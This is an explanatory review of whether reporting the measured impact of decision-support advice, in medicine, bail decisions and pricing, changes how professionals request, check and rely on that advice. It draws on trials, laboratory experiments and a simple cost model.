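# Does showing professionals the measured impact of decision-support advice change how they engage with it?

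## What impact feedback is, how it is calculated and what counts as engagement

Many professionals now work with a decision-support system, software that gives a recommendation or estimate to the person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use these systems to suggest diagnoses and question prescriptions, some courts use them to rate the risk of releasing an arrested person before trial, and retailers use them to propose prices. The professional can follow the advice, ignore it or look into it further. That choice depends partly on whether the advice is good, but most professionals have little evidence about that. A doctor sees how her patients fared, but not how they would have fared without the software.

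Suppose a hospital tells one of its doctors that an advice tool changed 12 of her last 100 diagnoses. She might then open the tool's explanations more often, because she now knows how much depends on them. She might ask for more data before letting the tool change another diagnosis. She might also decide that a tool with this much influence must be good and stop checking it, or she might carry on as before.

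Impact feedback is a numerical estimate, shown to a professional, of how much advice changed their results compared with deciding without it. The unit can be anything the profession counts, such as correct diagnoses, days in hospital, or revenue, which the clothing retailer Zara showed its pricing managers. The hospital's note doesn't quite meet this definition, because a changed diagnosis is not necessarily a better one.

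### Four messages about the same 100 patients

An invented example helps distinguish impact feedback from other things an employer might report. A doctor records a diagnosis for each of 100 patients before seeing the system's advice and a final diagnosis afterwards, and later tests establish what each patient had. Her first diagnoses are right for 80 patients, and the system's are right for 85. They disagree about 21 patients. She keeps her own diagnosis for 9 of these and switches to the system's for the other 12. Switching corrects 9 wrong diagnoses and replaces 3 right ones with wrong ones, so her final diagnoses are right for 86 patients.

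| Kind of feedback | What the doctor would read |
|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 86 of your 100 final diagnoses were right. |
| Accuracy comparison | Your first answers were right for 80 patients, the system's for 85. |
| Report on following advice | Your final diagnosis matched the advice in 91 cases. |
| Impact feedback | The advice corrected 9 of your diagnoses and spoiled 3, a net gain of 6. |

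Outcome feedback tells a person how a decision turned out, without estimating what the advice contributed. For example, a professional might get 80 decisions right alone and 86 with advice from a system that gets 85 right. The score of 86 alone doesn't establish whether the advice helped her or whether she even looked at it. An accuracy comparison sets her own accuracy beside the system's. This can wrongly suggest that she should always defer to the system because it gets 5 more decisions right than she does alone. Deferring every time would have given her 85, one fewer than she got by choosing when to follow the advice.

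The report on following advice is also misleading because it makes the advice seem more influential than it was. Her diagnosis matched the advice in 91 of 100 cases, but in 79 of those she had already reached the same diagnosis on her own.

Such a report is easy to produce because the software already logs the necessary data. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, built one for AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model to review a clinician's notes during the visit and return a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda tracked a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final signal on some part of the case was still red. Penda sent clinicians their own rate and their decile among their peers. Clinicians learned from this how often they had acted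 on warnings, but not whether doing so had helped their patients.

The same study, which OpenAI funded and co-authored, does include an estimate of impact. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These figures compare two groups, and they did not appear on anyone's report.

### Changed decisions and better results

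In the invented example, 12 is the effect of the advice on the doctor's decisions and 6 is its effect on her results. If the advice had corrected 6 diagnoses and made 6 correct ones wrong, it would still have changed 12, but her results would have been no better.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge choosing between cash bail and release without it saw a computed risk assessment in a random subset of hearings. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation about 70% of the time when the judge had not seen it and about 75.5% of the time when the judge had, a rise of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2. The error rate counted both cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble and release for people who would not. It did not change, so feedback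 to the judge that counted only changed decisions would have made the tool look more useful than it was.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Every version of the impact figure depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened if the same decision had been made without the advice. There are three ways to estimate what would have happened.

**Recording a first answer.** The invented example uses the simplest method, which is to make the professional commit to an answer before the advice appears. Some radiology software already works in this order. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, distinguishes concurrent readers, which show results while the radiologist interprets the scan, from second readers, which switch on only once the radiologist has finished. With a second reader, a hospital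 would only have to store the radiologist's first answer to have the data for an impact figure.

Committing to an answer before seeing advice changes how people use the advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 X-ray images of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the software's findings from the start, and the others had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. The second group agreed with the software less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their provisional diagnoses. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. Asking for an answer first makes impact easy to measure, but it also seems to reduce that impact, and in this experiment it lowered a measure of engagement too.

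Nineteen people at one company is a small sample. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians working on diagnostic cases, found a smaller difference when it scored the quality of their answers. Clinicians scored 85% with the AI's opinion first and 82% with it second, a gap that chance could explain, although the AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. An impact figure based on recorded first answers is best read as measuring the effect of advice given after people have already answered. The same advice might have a larger effect, good or bad, if people saw it from the start.

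**Withholding advice at random.** The software runs on every case but hides its output in some, chosen at random. Moja, Polo Friz and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations*, did this with 6,480 patients on the internal medicine wards of Vimercate Hospital in northern Italy. A commercial system with 262 clinical rules checked the patients' records and generated reminders, such as to lower a drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys. The system showed doctors the reminders for half the patients and only logged them for the other half.

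Doctors dealt with the problems behind 38.0% of the reminders they could see and 33.7% of those they could not see.

The trial hid reminders for one group of patients to measure that 33.7%. A hospital that counted only the visible reminders would have credited the system with 38 changes per 100, but its doctors would have made about 34 of them anyway, so the effect on decisions is a little over 4 per 100. This estimate may be too low, because the same doctors treated both groups and could apply what they learned from one patient's reminder to another patient whose reminder was hidden. The trial found no effect on patient outcomes. The median stay was 8 days in both groups, and 5.9% of patients died in hospital with reminders on display against 6.2% without, a difference well within chance. Moja and colleagues say the trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths.

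*Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (Doyle, Abraham and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of 3,511 doctors and other providers at Aurora Health Care in Wisconsin. Half were randomly given access to software that rates orders for expensive scans, such as CT and MRI, from 1 to 9 for appropriateness. If a provider with access placed a low-scoring order and a better option existed, a window popped up with the score and the alternatives. The software also scored the control group's orders but didn't show them the scores. Over a year, providers with access each placed about 1.1 fewer of the targeted orders (95% interval 0.1 to 2.1 fewer) than the control group's average of 17, a fall of roughly 6%. The total number of high-cost scans did not change significantly, which is not very surprising, since for an average provider 69% of the alerts offered another high-cost scan as an alternative.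 The trial did not follow patients' health, so it is evidence only about providers' decisions.

The choice of whom to randomise affects what feedback a trial can provide. At Aurora, each provider either had the advice all year or never had it, which gives a clean average for the group but no figure for any individual provider. Penda's trial has the same limit because it also assigned the tool by clinician, running it in a hidden "shadow mode" for the rest. At Vimercate, doctors had patients in both groups, so the hospital could in principle have calculated a figure for each doctor, though with the leakage just described. The main outcome in all these trials was what clinicians decided or how good the resulting care was, not whether anyone had examined the advice.

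Judges and doctors also face what statisticians call the selective labels problem: the decision determines which outcomes anybody gets to see. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved after a plain release. This looks fatal to any estimate of whether advice reduced errors, but Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random withholding gets around it. Because chance decides which hearings have advice, the share of people who would stay out of trouble is the same, on average, in hearings with advice and hearings without. Suppose the advice leads to 3 fewer correct releases per 100 hearings. Then those 3 harmless people must have ended up with cash bail, and the number of unnecessary bails has risen by 3, even though the court cannot point to any one of them. Write F for the share of hearings that end in a mistaken release and C for the share that end in a correct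 one, with a subscript 1 for hearings with advice and 0 for hearings without:

change in error rate = (F₁ − F₀) + (C₀ − C₁)

The court can observe everything on the right-hand side, so it can calculate the difference in error rates between the two groups. Impact feedback requires only this difference. The court still cannot know the error rate in either group.

Often nobody recorded the professional's answer before they saw the advice, and nobody withheld the advice in some cases for comparison. An analyst can then take decisions from before the system arrived, or from colleagues who lack it, adjust for recorded differences between cases, and predict what the professional would have decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues extend their method to this kind of data, with the extra assumption that, after the adjustment, the presence of advice is unrelated to anything else about the case that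 matters.

That assumption can easily fail. The first version of Penda's tool ran only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. If they pressed it more often for puzzling patients, visits with advice would contain more errors than visits without it, even if the advice had prevented many. An analyst can adjust for age and symptoms, which are in the record, but not for a clinician's unrecorded feeling that something was off. A modelled figure is probably the cheapest to produce, and it deserves the most suspicion, but on a dashboard it looks the same as one from a randomised trial.

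### How much of one person's figure is noise

Even a sound method can give a nearly useless number for a single professional. The doctor's net gain of 6 rests on just 12 changed diagnoses, and a different 100 patients would have brought a different dozen. To see how much the figure could move, score each case +1 if the advice corrected it, −1 if the advice spoiled it and 0 otherwise. The scores add up to 6. The standard error of that total, meaning its typical variation from one batch of 100 patients to the next, is

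√(9 + 3 − 6²/100) = √11.64 ≈ 3.4

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 6 ± 6.7, or about −0.7 to 12.7. Her record is compatible with a tool that does anything from slightly more harm than good to adding a dozen correct diagnoses per hundred patients. With 400 patients and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 2.7 and 9.3 per hundred.

Random withholding makes the estimate less precise because it compares different patients. Suppose the hospital showed the advice for 50 patients and hid it for 50, and the doctor was right 43 times with it and 40 times without. The gain is still 6 points (86% against 80%), but the interval now runs from about −9 to 21 points. She would need around 600 patients for the interval around a gain of this size to exclude zero.

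Even results pooled across several people may not show a clear impact. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a study of AI assistance in reading scans, radiologists read 240 imaging studies alone and then again with the AI, on average about six days later. Their top three diagnoses included the right one 181 times without the AI and 188 times with it. The net gain of 7 was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), though it could look like good news in a feedback note.

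Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, estimated the effect of AI separately for each of 140 radiologists, most of whom read 30 chest X-ray cases with AI and 30 without. The radiologists gave probabilities for a range of conditions, and the researchers measured how far these were from a reference value on a scale of 0 to 100. The estimated effects ranged from a 1.4-point reduction in error to a 1.3-point increase. This spread is partly due to chance, so for part of the analysis the researchers used shrinkage, which moves each radiologist's estimate towards the group average, and moves noisier estimates further. After shrinkage, AI still reduced error by about 0.5 points on average for the half who benefited more, and increased it by about 0.4 points for the other half.

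If the doctor's colleagues gained an average of 2 diagnoses per hundred, and their true gains varied around that with a standard deviation of 2, shrinkage would reduce her estimated gain from 6 to about 3. The honest figure to print in her note might well be 3, though it would make the note less exciting to read.

Yu and colleagues also found a false pattern in their own data. When they used the same cases to measure both a radiologist's unaided skill and the benefit from AI, the weaker radiologists appeared to benefit much more. When they measured skill and benefit on separate sets of cases, the relationship was no longer significant. This is regression to the mean. A radiologist who has an unlucky run without AI looks weak, and then seems to have been helped by AI once the luck evens out. The same effect can easily distort an evaluation of impact feedback. If a hospital sends the figure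 to doctors after a bad month, many of them will improve whether or not the feedback has any effect.

### Engagement and reliance

Engagement is the observable effort a professional puts into advice, such as requesting it, opening its explanation, asking for more data or checking it. Reliance is how closely the final decision follows the advice, whether or not the professional examined it. The usual measures of both are incomplete.

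| | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Information requests: recorded acts of asking for more than the system first showed | Whether the person used the answer |
| Engagement | Explanation openings | Whether the person read the explanation |
| Engagement | Time with the advice on screen | Phone calls and other interruptions |
| Engagement | Checks, such as a repeat test or a look at the guideline | Checks made outside the software |
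| Reliance | Adherence: the share of recommendations accepted unchanged | Whether the person had already reached the same answer |
| Reliance | Overrides: decisions that depart from the recommendation | The reason for departing |
| Reliance | Weight of advice | Whether the person gave the advice any thought |

Whether a click counts as engagement depends on whether the person had a choice. At Aurora, the alert included a link to the evidence behind the recommendation, which providers could choose to open. At Penda, a yellow signal appeared as a bell that clinicians could tap if they wished. Opening either one was voluntary, so it is some evidence of interest. A red signal at Penda produced a pop-up that clinicians had to acknowledge before they could continue, so closing it is not evidence of interest in the advice.

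Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates. It is the change from first to final estimate divided by the distance from first estimate to advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a person first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Calculating it also requires recording a first answer, which has the side effects that Fogliato and colleagues found. Someone who always averages the two numbers can also get the same weight as someone who studied the explanation and concluded that the true value was halfway between them.

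Relying on advice is different from engaging with it. A doctor at Aurora could accept the suggested scan without opening the evidence link, while a colleague could open the link, read the guideline, decide that it did not fit this patient and place the original order. A count of adherence would include only the first doctor, who never looked at the evidence. Korom and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in Penda's left-in-red rate, where a high value could mean that clinicians had not seen the warnings, had not read them, or had read them and disagreed.

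Reliance without engagement can become automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. How much checking is enough depends on the time and effort a check takes and what it is likely to catch, so a low rate of checking does not prove bias by itself. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The invented doctor disagreed with her system 21 times. She followed it 9 times when it was right and rejected it 5 times when it was wrong, so she chose well in 14 of the 21 cases, which her adherence rate of 91% does not measure.

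Measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing the correct answer for each case. These answers were known in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where four radiologists acted as second readers of breast-screening cases after either an AI system or another radiologist had given a first opinion. The odds that they would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This is good evidence about correct overrides, but it does not show how closely the second readers looked at cases where they kept the first opinion.

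Direct measures of engagement are scarce. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people, most with medical training, tried AI systems that explain their output. It lists 29 studies that measured trust, 23 that measured how well users performed the task and 12 that measured speed. Only three measured curiosity about the explanation, the listed measure closest to engagement, and two measured reliance.

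## Why impact feedback could raise or lower engagement

A professional who sees impact feedback might learn how good the system is, correct an inflated view of her own judgment, remember a goal she had neglected, or feel her pride hurt. If the feedback leads her to consult the system more often, the extra advice could wear her out. These ideas come from general research on advice and feedback, so applying them to impact feedback is partly guesswork.

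### A simple model of asking and checking

The following model is an invented illustration, not a published theory. Suppose an error costs 100, in whatever unit the profession uses, and asking for advice or checking it costs 4 in time and effort. If advice is optional and a doctor would simply adopt it, asking pays when

(system accuracy − own accuracy) × loss from an error > cost of asking

If the advice is already on her screen, checking it pays when

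chance the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals this × loss from an error > cost of checking

Both rules use the accuracies she believes, and feedback can change those beliefs. Suppose she thinks she is right 80% of the time on her own. If she thinks the system is right 82% of the time, she expects to gain 2 percentage points by asking, which is too little to justify it, so she doesn't ask. If feedback raises her estimate of the system's accuracy to 90%, the expected gain is 10 points and she starts asking.

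Suppose catching an error in the system's advice is worth 100 to a professional, and a check has a 50% chance of revealing an error if there is one. If she believes the system is right 85% of the time, a check is worth 0.15 × 0.5 × 100 = 7.5 to her, which is more than the effort it takes, so she checks. If feedback raises that belief to 95%, a check is worth only 2.5, which is less than the effort, so she stops.

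| Believed system accuracy | Gain from asking | Does she ask? | Value of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 2 | No | 9 | Yes |
| 85% | 5 | Yes | 7.5 | Yes |
| 90% | 10 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| 95% | 15 | Yes | 2.5 | No |

Favourable feedback can therefore increase requests for advice while reducing checks on it, so whether a hospital reports a rise or a fall in engagement could depend on which it counts. Checking less is not necessarily careless. If the system is right 95% of the time, she is correct to stop checking, at least when the loss from an error is no more than 100.

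Impact feedback fits the asking rule well because it directly estimates the gain from advice. The doctor whose advice gained her 6 diagnoses per 100 patients would ask if she used that figure, since it exceeds the 4 needed to justify asking. But the estimate was very uncertain, and shrinkage reduced it to about 3, at which the rule favors not asking.

The figure is much less useful for the checking rule, which depends on how often the system is wrong. Her system was wrong for 15 of the 100 patients, but she might assume from its good net gain that it rarely makes mistakes.

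### Learning how good the adviser is

Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinion, a tendency called egocentric discounting. They formed a view of an adviser quickly, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain. If the same holds for software, a professional's first impact report should matter a great deal, and an unfavourable figure should reduce her requests for advice more than an equally large favourable one would increase them.

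People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinions but not for anyone else's (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012). An impact figure might partly make up for this by giving a doctor grounds to trust advice whose reasoning she can't see. She could then be less interested in the explanation, since she has another reason to accept the advice, or she might open it to find out how the system did better than she did. The theory doesn't settle which is more likely.

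Discounting advice usually hurts performance in the laboratory. According to *Seeking advice*, people usually do best by averaging their own estimate with the advice, but they do so in only some cases. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but argues that their caution makes sense outside the laboratory, where too much trust can have very bad consequences. A doctor may reasonably be similarly cautious about an impact figure calculated by the software's vendor.

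*Seeking advice* points out that this research has largely examined what people do with advice once they have it, so most of it measures reliance. A recent exception, *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026), tests something very close to the asking rule. Its 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. In the simplest version, each participant had one computerised adviser, which was equally likely to be perfect or no better than a coin toss. The first piece of advice was free, the second cost 5, and a correct guess earned 500.

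With seven green balls, a participant who always guesses green is right 70% of the time. An adviser whose first advice is "green" has a 58% chance of being perfect, so its next advice will be right about 79% of the time. That advice is worth (0.79 − 0.70) × 500, or about 46. If the first advice is "blue", the adviser is more likely to be defective. Its next advice will be right only 69% of the time, which is less often than always guessing green, so it isn't worth paying for.

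The participants didn't behave this way. The colour of the first advice made no difference to whether they bought more or how much they were willing to pay. Between 22% and 34% of them, depending on the version of the experiment, bought either all the advice on offer or none. The others tended to repeat their last purchasing decision if they had guessed correctly in that round, even though every round had new advisers. About half didn't change their opinion of the adviser's quality.

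This result is evidence that the asking rule doesn't describe how people behave, and it bears on engagement because buying advice is a kind of information request. It is weaker evidence against impact feedback, because Bregolin and colleagues' participants had to work out an adviser's quality from one colour and some probability theory, which they would not need to do with an impact figure. Even so, people who buy advice out of habit may keep buying it after reading the figure.

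### Overrating one's own judgment

A professional can also undervalue advice because she overestimates her own accuracy. Suppose the doctor believes she is right 88% of the time, but the true figure is 80%. A system she believes is right 90% of the time then seems to offer a gain of only 2 percentage points. If she learns her true accuracy, the gain becomes 10 points and she starts asking for advice, though her opinion of the system hasn't changed. In this model, correcting her overconfidence would change her requests but not her checks, because the checking rule doesn't include her own accuracy.

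The idea that confidence makes people resist advice is well established. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) traces it to earlier work, including Gino and Moore (2007) and See and colleagues (2011), and calls confidence in one's own competence the main reason experts underuse advice.

Their own experiment on financial decisions illustrates the pattern. On the first two questions, before any advice, the participants who rated themselves most expert were much more confident than everyone else (an average of about 75 out of 100, against 56) but only slightly more accurate (right about 79% of the time, against 74%). When every question later came with advice, they accepted it in 38% of cases, while the others accepted it in 73%.

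These are differences between people, so they don't show that lowering someone's confidence would make her accept more advice, let alone examine it. Laboratory experiments have tried to correct overconfidence directly, whereas impact feedback would do it indirectly, because a doctor who reads that the advice corrected 9 of her diagnoses also learns that she got those 9 wrong.

### Attention and self-image

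Feedback can also change behaviour without teaching people anything about accuracy. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) proposed feedback intervention theory, which starts from the idea that people compare their results with a goal and act to close the gap. In this theory, people can attend to only a few gaps at a time, and feedback affects behaviour by shifting their attention. It can direct their attention to the details of a task, to the effort they put into it, or to themselves.

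Impact feedback could raise engagement by drawing attention to a neglected goal. Suppose a manager who sets clearance prices thinks mostly about emptying the shelves, and so treats a pricing error as a loss of 50 when it really costs 100. She estimates the system's accuracy at 85% and her own at 80%. Asking is then worth 2.5 to her and checking 3.75, both below the cost of 4. If a report on revenue brought the full loss to mind, these values would double to 5 and 7.5, and she would start to ask and to check. This mechanism may explain the results at Zara, where the feedback made revenue more salient to pricing managers.

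Feedback is more likely to cause problems when it draws people's attention to themselves. Kluger and DeNisi report in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), a shorter account of the theory, that feedback improved performance on average across 607 comparisons but worsened it in more than a third of them. Praise and destructive criticism both led to smaller improvements than feedback without cues to the self. Their explanation is that thinking about oneself takes mental effort away from the task and stirs up emotions that interfere with it.

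Feedback showing that a system helped often also shows that its user was wrong. A doctor who reads "The advice corrected 9 of your diagnoses" could easily take it as a list of her mistakes. She might respond by avoiding the system, or by asking for more explanations so that she can prove it wrong, which would count as higher engagement. Wording could matter, because a sentence about which kinds of case the system helps with would probably direct more attention to the task than a sentence about how often it corrected her.

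Kluger and DeNisi found no average difference between feedback about success and feedback about failure, so a favourable figure is not clearly safer to send than an unfavourable one. They suggest that people think more about the task when the result is further from the goal, in either direction, but that a more favourable result also makes them feel better and think more about other things. A large favourable figure might therefore make a doctor both more alert to the advice and more inclined to turn to something else.

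The theory's predictions for professionals are also uncertain because feedback helps more when a task is familiar or simple. Reading a chest scan, for example, is familiar to a radiologist but complex. Kluger and DeNisi recommend combining feedback with clear goals and testing whether it works.

All of this evidence is about performance, so it can't show whether a doctor's results improved because she checked the advice more carefully or because she accepted more of it. Kluger and DeNisi also criticise an influential earlier review for confusing people's wish to hear feedback with a wish to do better. Researchers could make the same mistake with impact reports, because a doctor who opens every report about her own record may never open an explanation of the advice.

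### The burden of frequent advice

Reading a recommendation and comparing it with one's own opinion takes effort, even when the recommendation is good. *Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory (CP-FIT)* adapts feedback theory to health care, using 65 papers on 73 feedback schemes. According to the systematic review *Process and Implementation Elements of Measurement Feedback Systems*, the theory holds that feedback works better when it demands less, because staff and organisations have limited capacity. An impact report is one more thing to read, and it creates further work if it persuades people to request more advice.

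In the model, burden increases the effort of asking and checking. If the effort of checking rises from 4 to 8 for a tired doctor, she stops checking a system she believes is right 85% of the time, because the benefit of a check stays at 7.5.

Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found that advice influenced people more when they saw it less often. Participants recruited online estimated the risk that each of 50 defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. After making a first estimate, one group always saw an algorithm's estimate, another saw it only when a second program judged that it would help, and a third saw it at random. The measure of the advice's influence on people's estimates was 0.32 when it always appeared, 0.81 when the program chose when to show it, and 0.77 when it appeared at random. Since random timing had nearly the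 same effect as the program's timing, the frequency of the advice seems to have mattered more than its relevance. The study measured reliance, so it doesn't establish that people were less tired or read the rarer advice more closely.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested the burden explanation more directly. They recruited 600 people online and analysed responses from the 455 who passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each person made eight decisions about topics such as credit cards and retirement savings, each with two good answers and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an answer, saw a recommendation with a written explanation, and could then change their choice, but they never learned whether they had been right.

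The researchers told one group that the AI would advise on every question. They told the other group that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and this group saw the message "No advice available" on two questions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two questions, the AI recommended to both groups a good answer that the participant hadn't chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

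| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Acceptance, everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Reported burden (1 to 5), self-rated experts | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Reported burden (1 to 5), everyone else | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The self-rated experts were the 115 people who scored in roughly the top 30% on a short questionnaire about financial skill, and many had probably never worked in finance. Withholding advice raised their acceptance by 15 percentage points. Acceptance fell by 5 points among everyone else, which could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% when the AI kept advising and rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes withheld advice. Withholding advice therefore seems mainly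 to have prevented a decline.

Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that the path through reported burden raised experts' acceptance by about 2.3 points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.2), a small part of the 15-point rise. This supports a weaker claim than theirs, which is that relief from burden accounts for the effect. Their statistical model also assumed that, apart from its effect on burden, withholding advice affected experts and everyone else equally, so it could not detect any other reason why experts in particular might respond. Participants rated the burden only after finishing all eight questions, so those who had rejected the advice might have remembered it as more tiresome.

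The two groups also differed in more than the amount of advice. On questions where one group saw no advice, the other saw a recommendation for one of the good answers, even if the participant had already picked the other good one. Over the first six questions, the AI's advice disagreed with participants' answers about three times on average in the group that always received advice, compared with once in the other group. Perhaps the experts grew tired of pointless corrections, but the researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, in a test that had only 55 people.

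The experiment provides little evidence about engagement. On the last two questions, self-rated experts took about 40 seconds to give a final answer after seeing the advice if the AI had sometimes withheld advice before, and 43 seconds if it had always advised. Those whose AI had sometimes withheld advice accepted more of it without spending longer on it. They also gave more correct answers, 87% against 78%, though they had been somewhat ahead before seeing the advice. The experiment included no impact feedback, so it supports only a warning that an impact report that leads users to request more advice could make confident users less receptive later.

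### What the model leaves out

The asking rule assumes that a person who requests advice will adopt it unchecked. Someone who plans to check the advice can benefit from a less accurate system. If the doctor believes the system is 82% accurate, asking alone gains 2, which is less than the cost of 4. Asking and then checking cuts her error rate from 20% to 9%, if she can correct any error she finds, which gains 11 for a combined cost of 8. Requests and checks might then increase together.

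The model also leaves out curiosity. In a survey after Bregolin and colleagues' experiment, most participants said they bought advice for cognitive rather than practical reasons, which suggests that curiosity motivated them more than winning did. A surprising impact figure might make a doctor open an explanation even when the decision is easy.

Impact feedback could also raise engagement through accountability. A doctor who expects to defend her decision to a colleague may open the explanation of the advice to leave a record that she did. If her manager also receives the impact report, she may do this more often, whatever the measured impact.

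Checking can also teach a person something useful for the next case, so the model may understate its value. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people's first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 52% of cases when they never saw advice, 58% when they always saw it, and 62% when the program chose when to show it. People seem to have learned from the advice even though they had to give an estimate before seeing it.

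Many professionals open or dismiss explanations out of habit, so feedback that changes their beliefs may take a long time to change their behaviour, if it does at all.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

If professionals requested advice more often after a favourable report, several mechanisms could explain the increase. Recording requests for advice separately from checks of that advice would rule out some of them, and comparing impact feedback with simpler messages would rule out others.

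| Mechanism | Requests for advice | Checks on advice | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that the system is good | Rise | Fall | A statement of the system's accuracy has the same effect |
| Correcting overconfidence | Rise | No change | A score for unaided accuracy has the same effect, mainly on people who overrated themselves |
| Attention to a neglected goal | Rise | Rise | A reminder of the goal without any figure has the same effect |
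| Threat to self-image | Rise or fall | Rise or fall | The effect changes when the same figure describes the system's strengths instead of the person's mistakes |
| Burden | Fall | Fall | The effect grows with the amount of advice, whether the figure is good or bad |

Mechanisms can also cancel each other out. Suppose a report raises a manager's estimate of the system's accuracy from 85% to 92.5% and also doubles her estimate of the loss from an error, from 50 to 100. A check was worth 0.15 × 0.5 × 50 = 3.75 to her before the report, and it is worth 0.075 × 0.5 × 100 = 3.75 afterwards. She would check as often as before, so a trial that measured only checks would show no effect.

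## Laboratory experiments and a study of hiring professionals

Laboratory software can hide advice until a participant asks for it, so researchers can count requests separately from decisions that follow the advice. Two sets of experiments on feedback used this design, and most participants in both were students. Other experiments showed everyone the advice and measured only how much they relied on it. One of these recruited 900 people who had hired staff, the closest this kind of research comes to studying professionals doing their own work.

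None of the experiments showed people how much the advice had improved or worsened their performance, though three came close. The rest used outcome feedback, accuracy comparisons or scores for the person's own performance.

### Pressing a key for advice

Researchers at the University of New South Wales asked psychology students to judge whether a field of moving dots was drifting left or right. In the easier displays, 20% or 25% of the dots moved together to the left or right, and in the harder ones 1% or 2% did. An algorithm could help, and the researchers told the students that it was right 70% of the time on both kinds of display. Students working alone were right about 95% of the time on the easier displays and did little better than guessing on the harder ones. The best strategy was to ignore the algorithm on the easier displays and follow it on the harder ones.

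Two preliminary experiments examined students' reliance on advice that was shown automatically, and did not vary the feedback. In one, 55 students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal, and in the other, 32 students judged the dots. The advice raised accuracy on the harder images by 13 percentage points for mammograms and 4 points for dots. Students with advice still got only about 60% of the harder images right, when following the algorithm would have given them 70%.

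In the next experiment, students had to press a key and wait one second to see the algorithm's answer. The researchers analysed data from 162 students, who each judged up to 480 displays in six blocks. After each block, some students saw a summary of how often they had asked for advice and their accuracy on easier and harder displays separately. The researchers also had some students practise beforehand on only easier displays and others on both kinds.

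The summaries made no overall difference to how often students asked for advice, but their effect depended on what the students had practised on. Students who had practised on both kinds asked on 27% of displays if they saw summaries and 21% if they didn't, a difference that chance could explain. Among students who had practised only on the easier kind, the summaries reduced requests from 24% to 15%. The researchers tentatively suggest that these students used the summaries to follow their own progress on an unfamiliar task instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

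Practice had a clearer effect. Students who had already tried the harder displays, and had learned after each answer whether they were right, later asked for advice on 40% of them, compared with 30% for the other students. Finding out that they were guessing seems to have increased requests for advice more than reading a score did.

The last experiment, with 65 students, included something close to impact feedback. Everyone now saw the algorithm's accuracy beside their own after each block. About half also read a hint that following the algorithm on every harder display would get 70% of them right. After each block, this group saw how much better or worse they would have scored on the harder displays by doing so. A student who got 60% right in a block where the algorithm got 70% would have read that she could have done 10 points better. The feedback differed from impact feedback in comparing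 students' scores with always following the advice instead of with deciding alone.

Students who saw the line asked for advice on 56% of the harder displays and 17% of the easier ones, compared with 47% and 11% for students who did not. The average difference was 7.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 19, so the experiment was too small to rule out either a substantial increase or no effect. Accuracy on the harder displays was nearly the same in the two groups, at 65% and 63%.

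The researchers conclude that chances to learn about an algorithm encourage people to verify its recommendations as well as rely on them. They measure verification by how often students asked for advice on easier displays. A student who can already see which way the dots are moving doesn't need help, so she may be asking to test the algorithm against an answer she knows. Students made these requests more often in the last experiment than in the one before, where they asked on about 8% of the easier displays.

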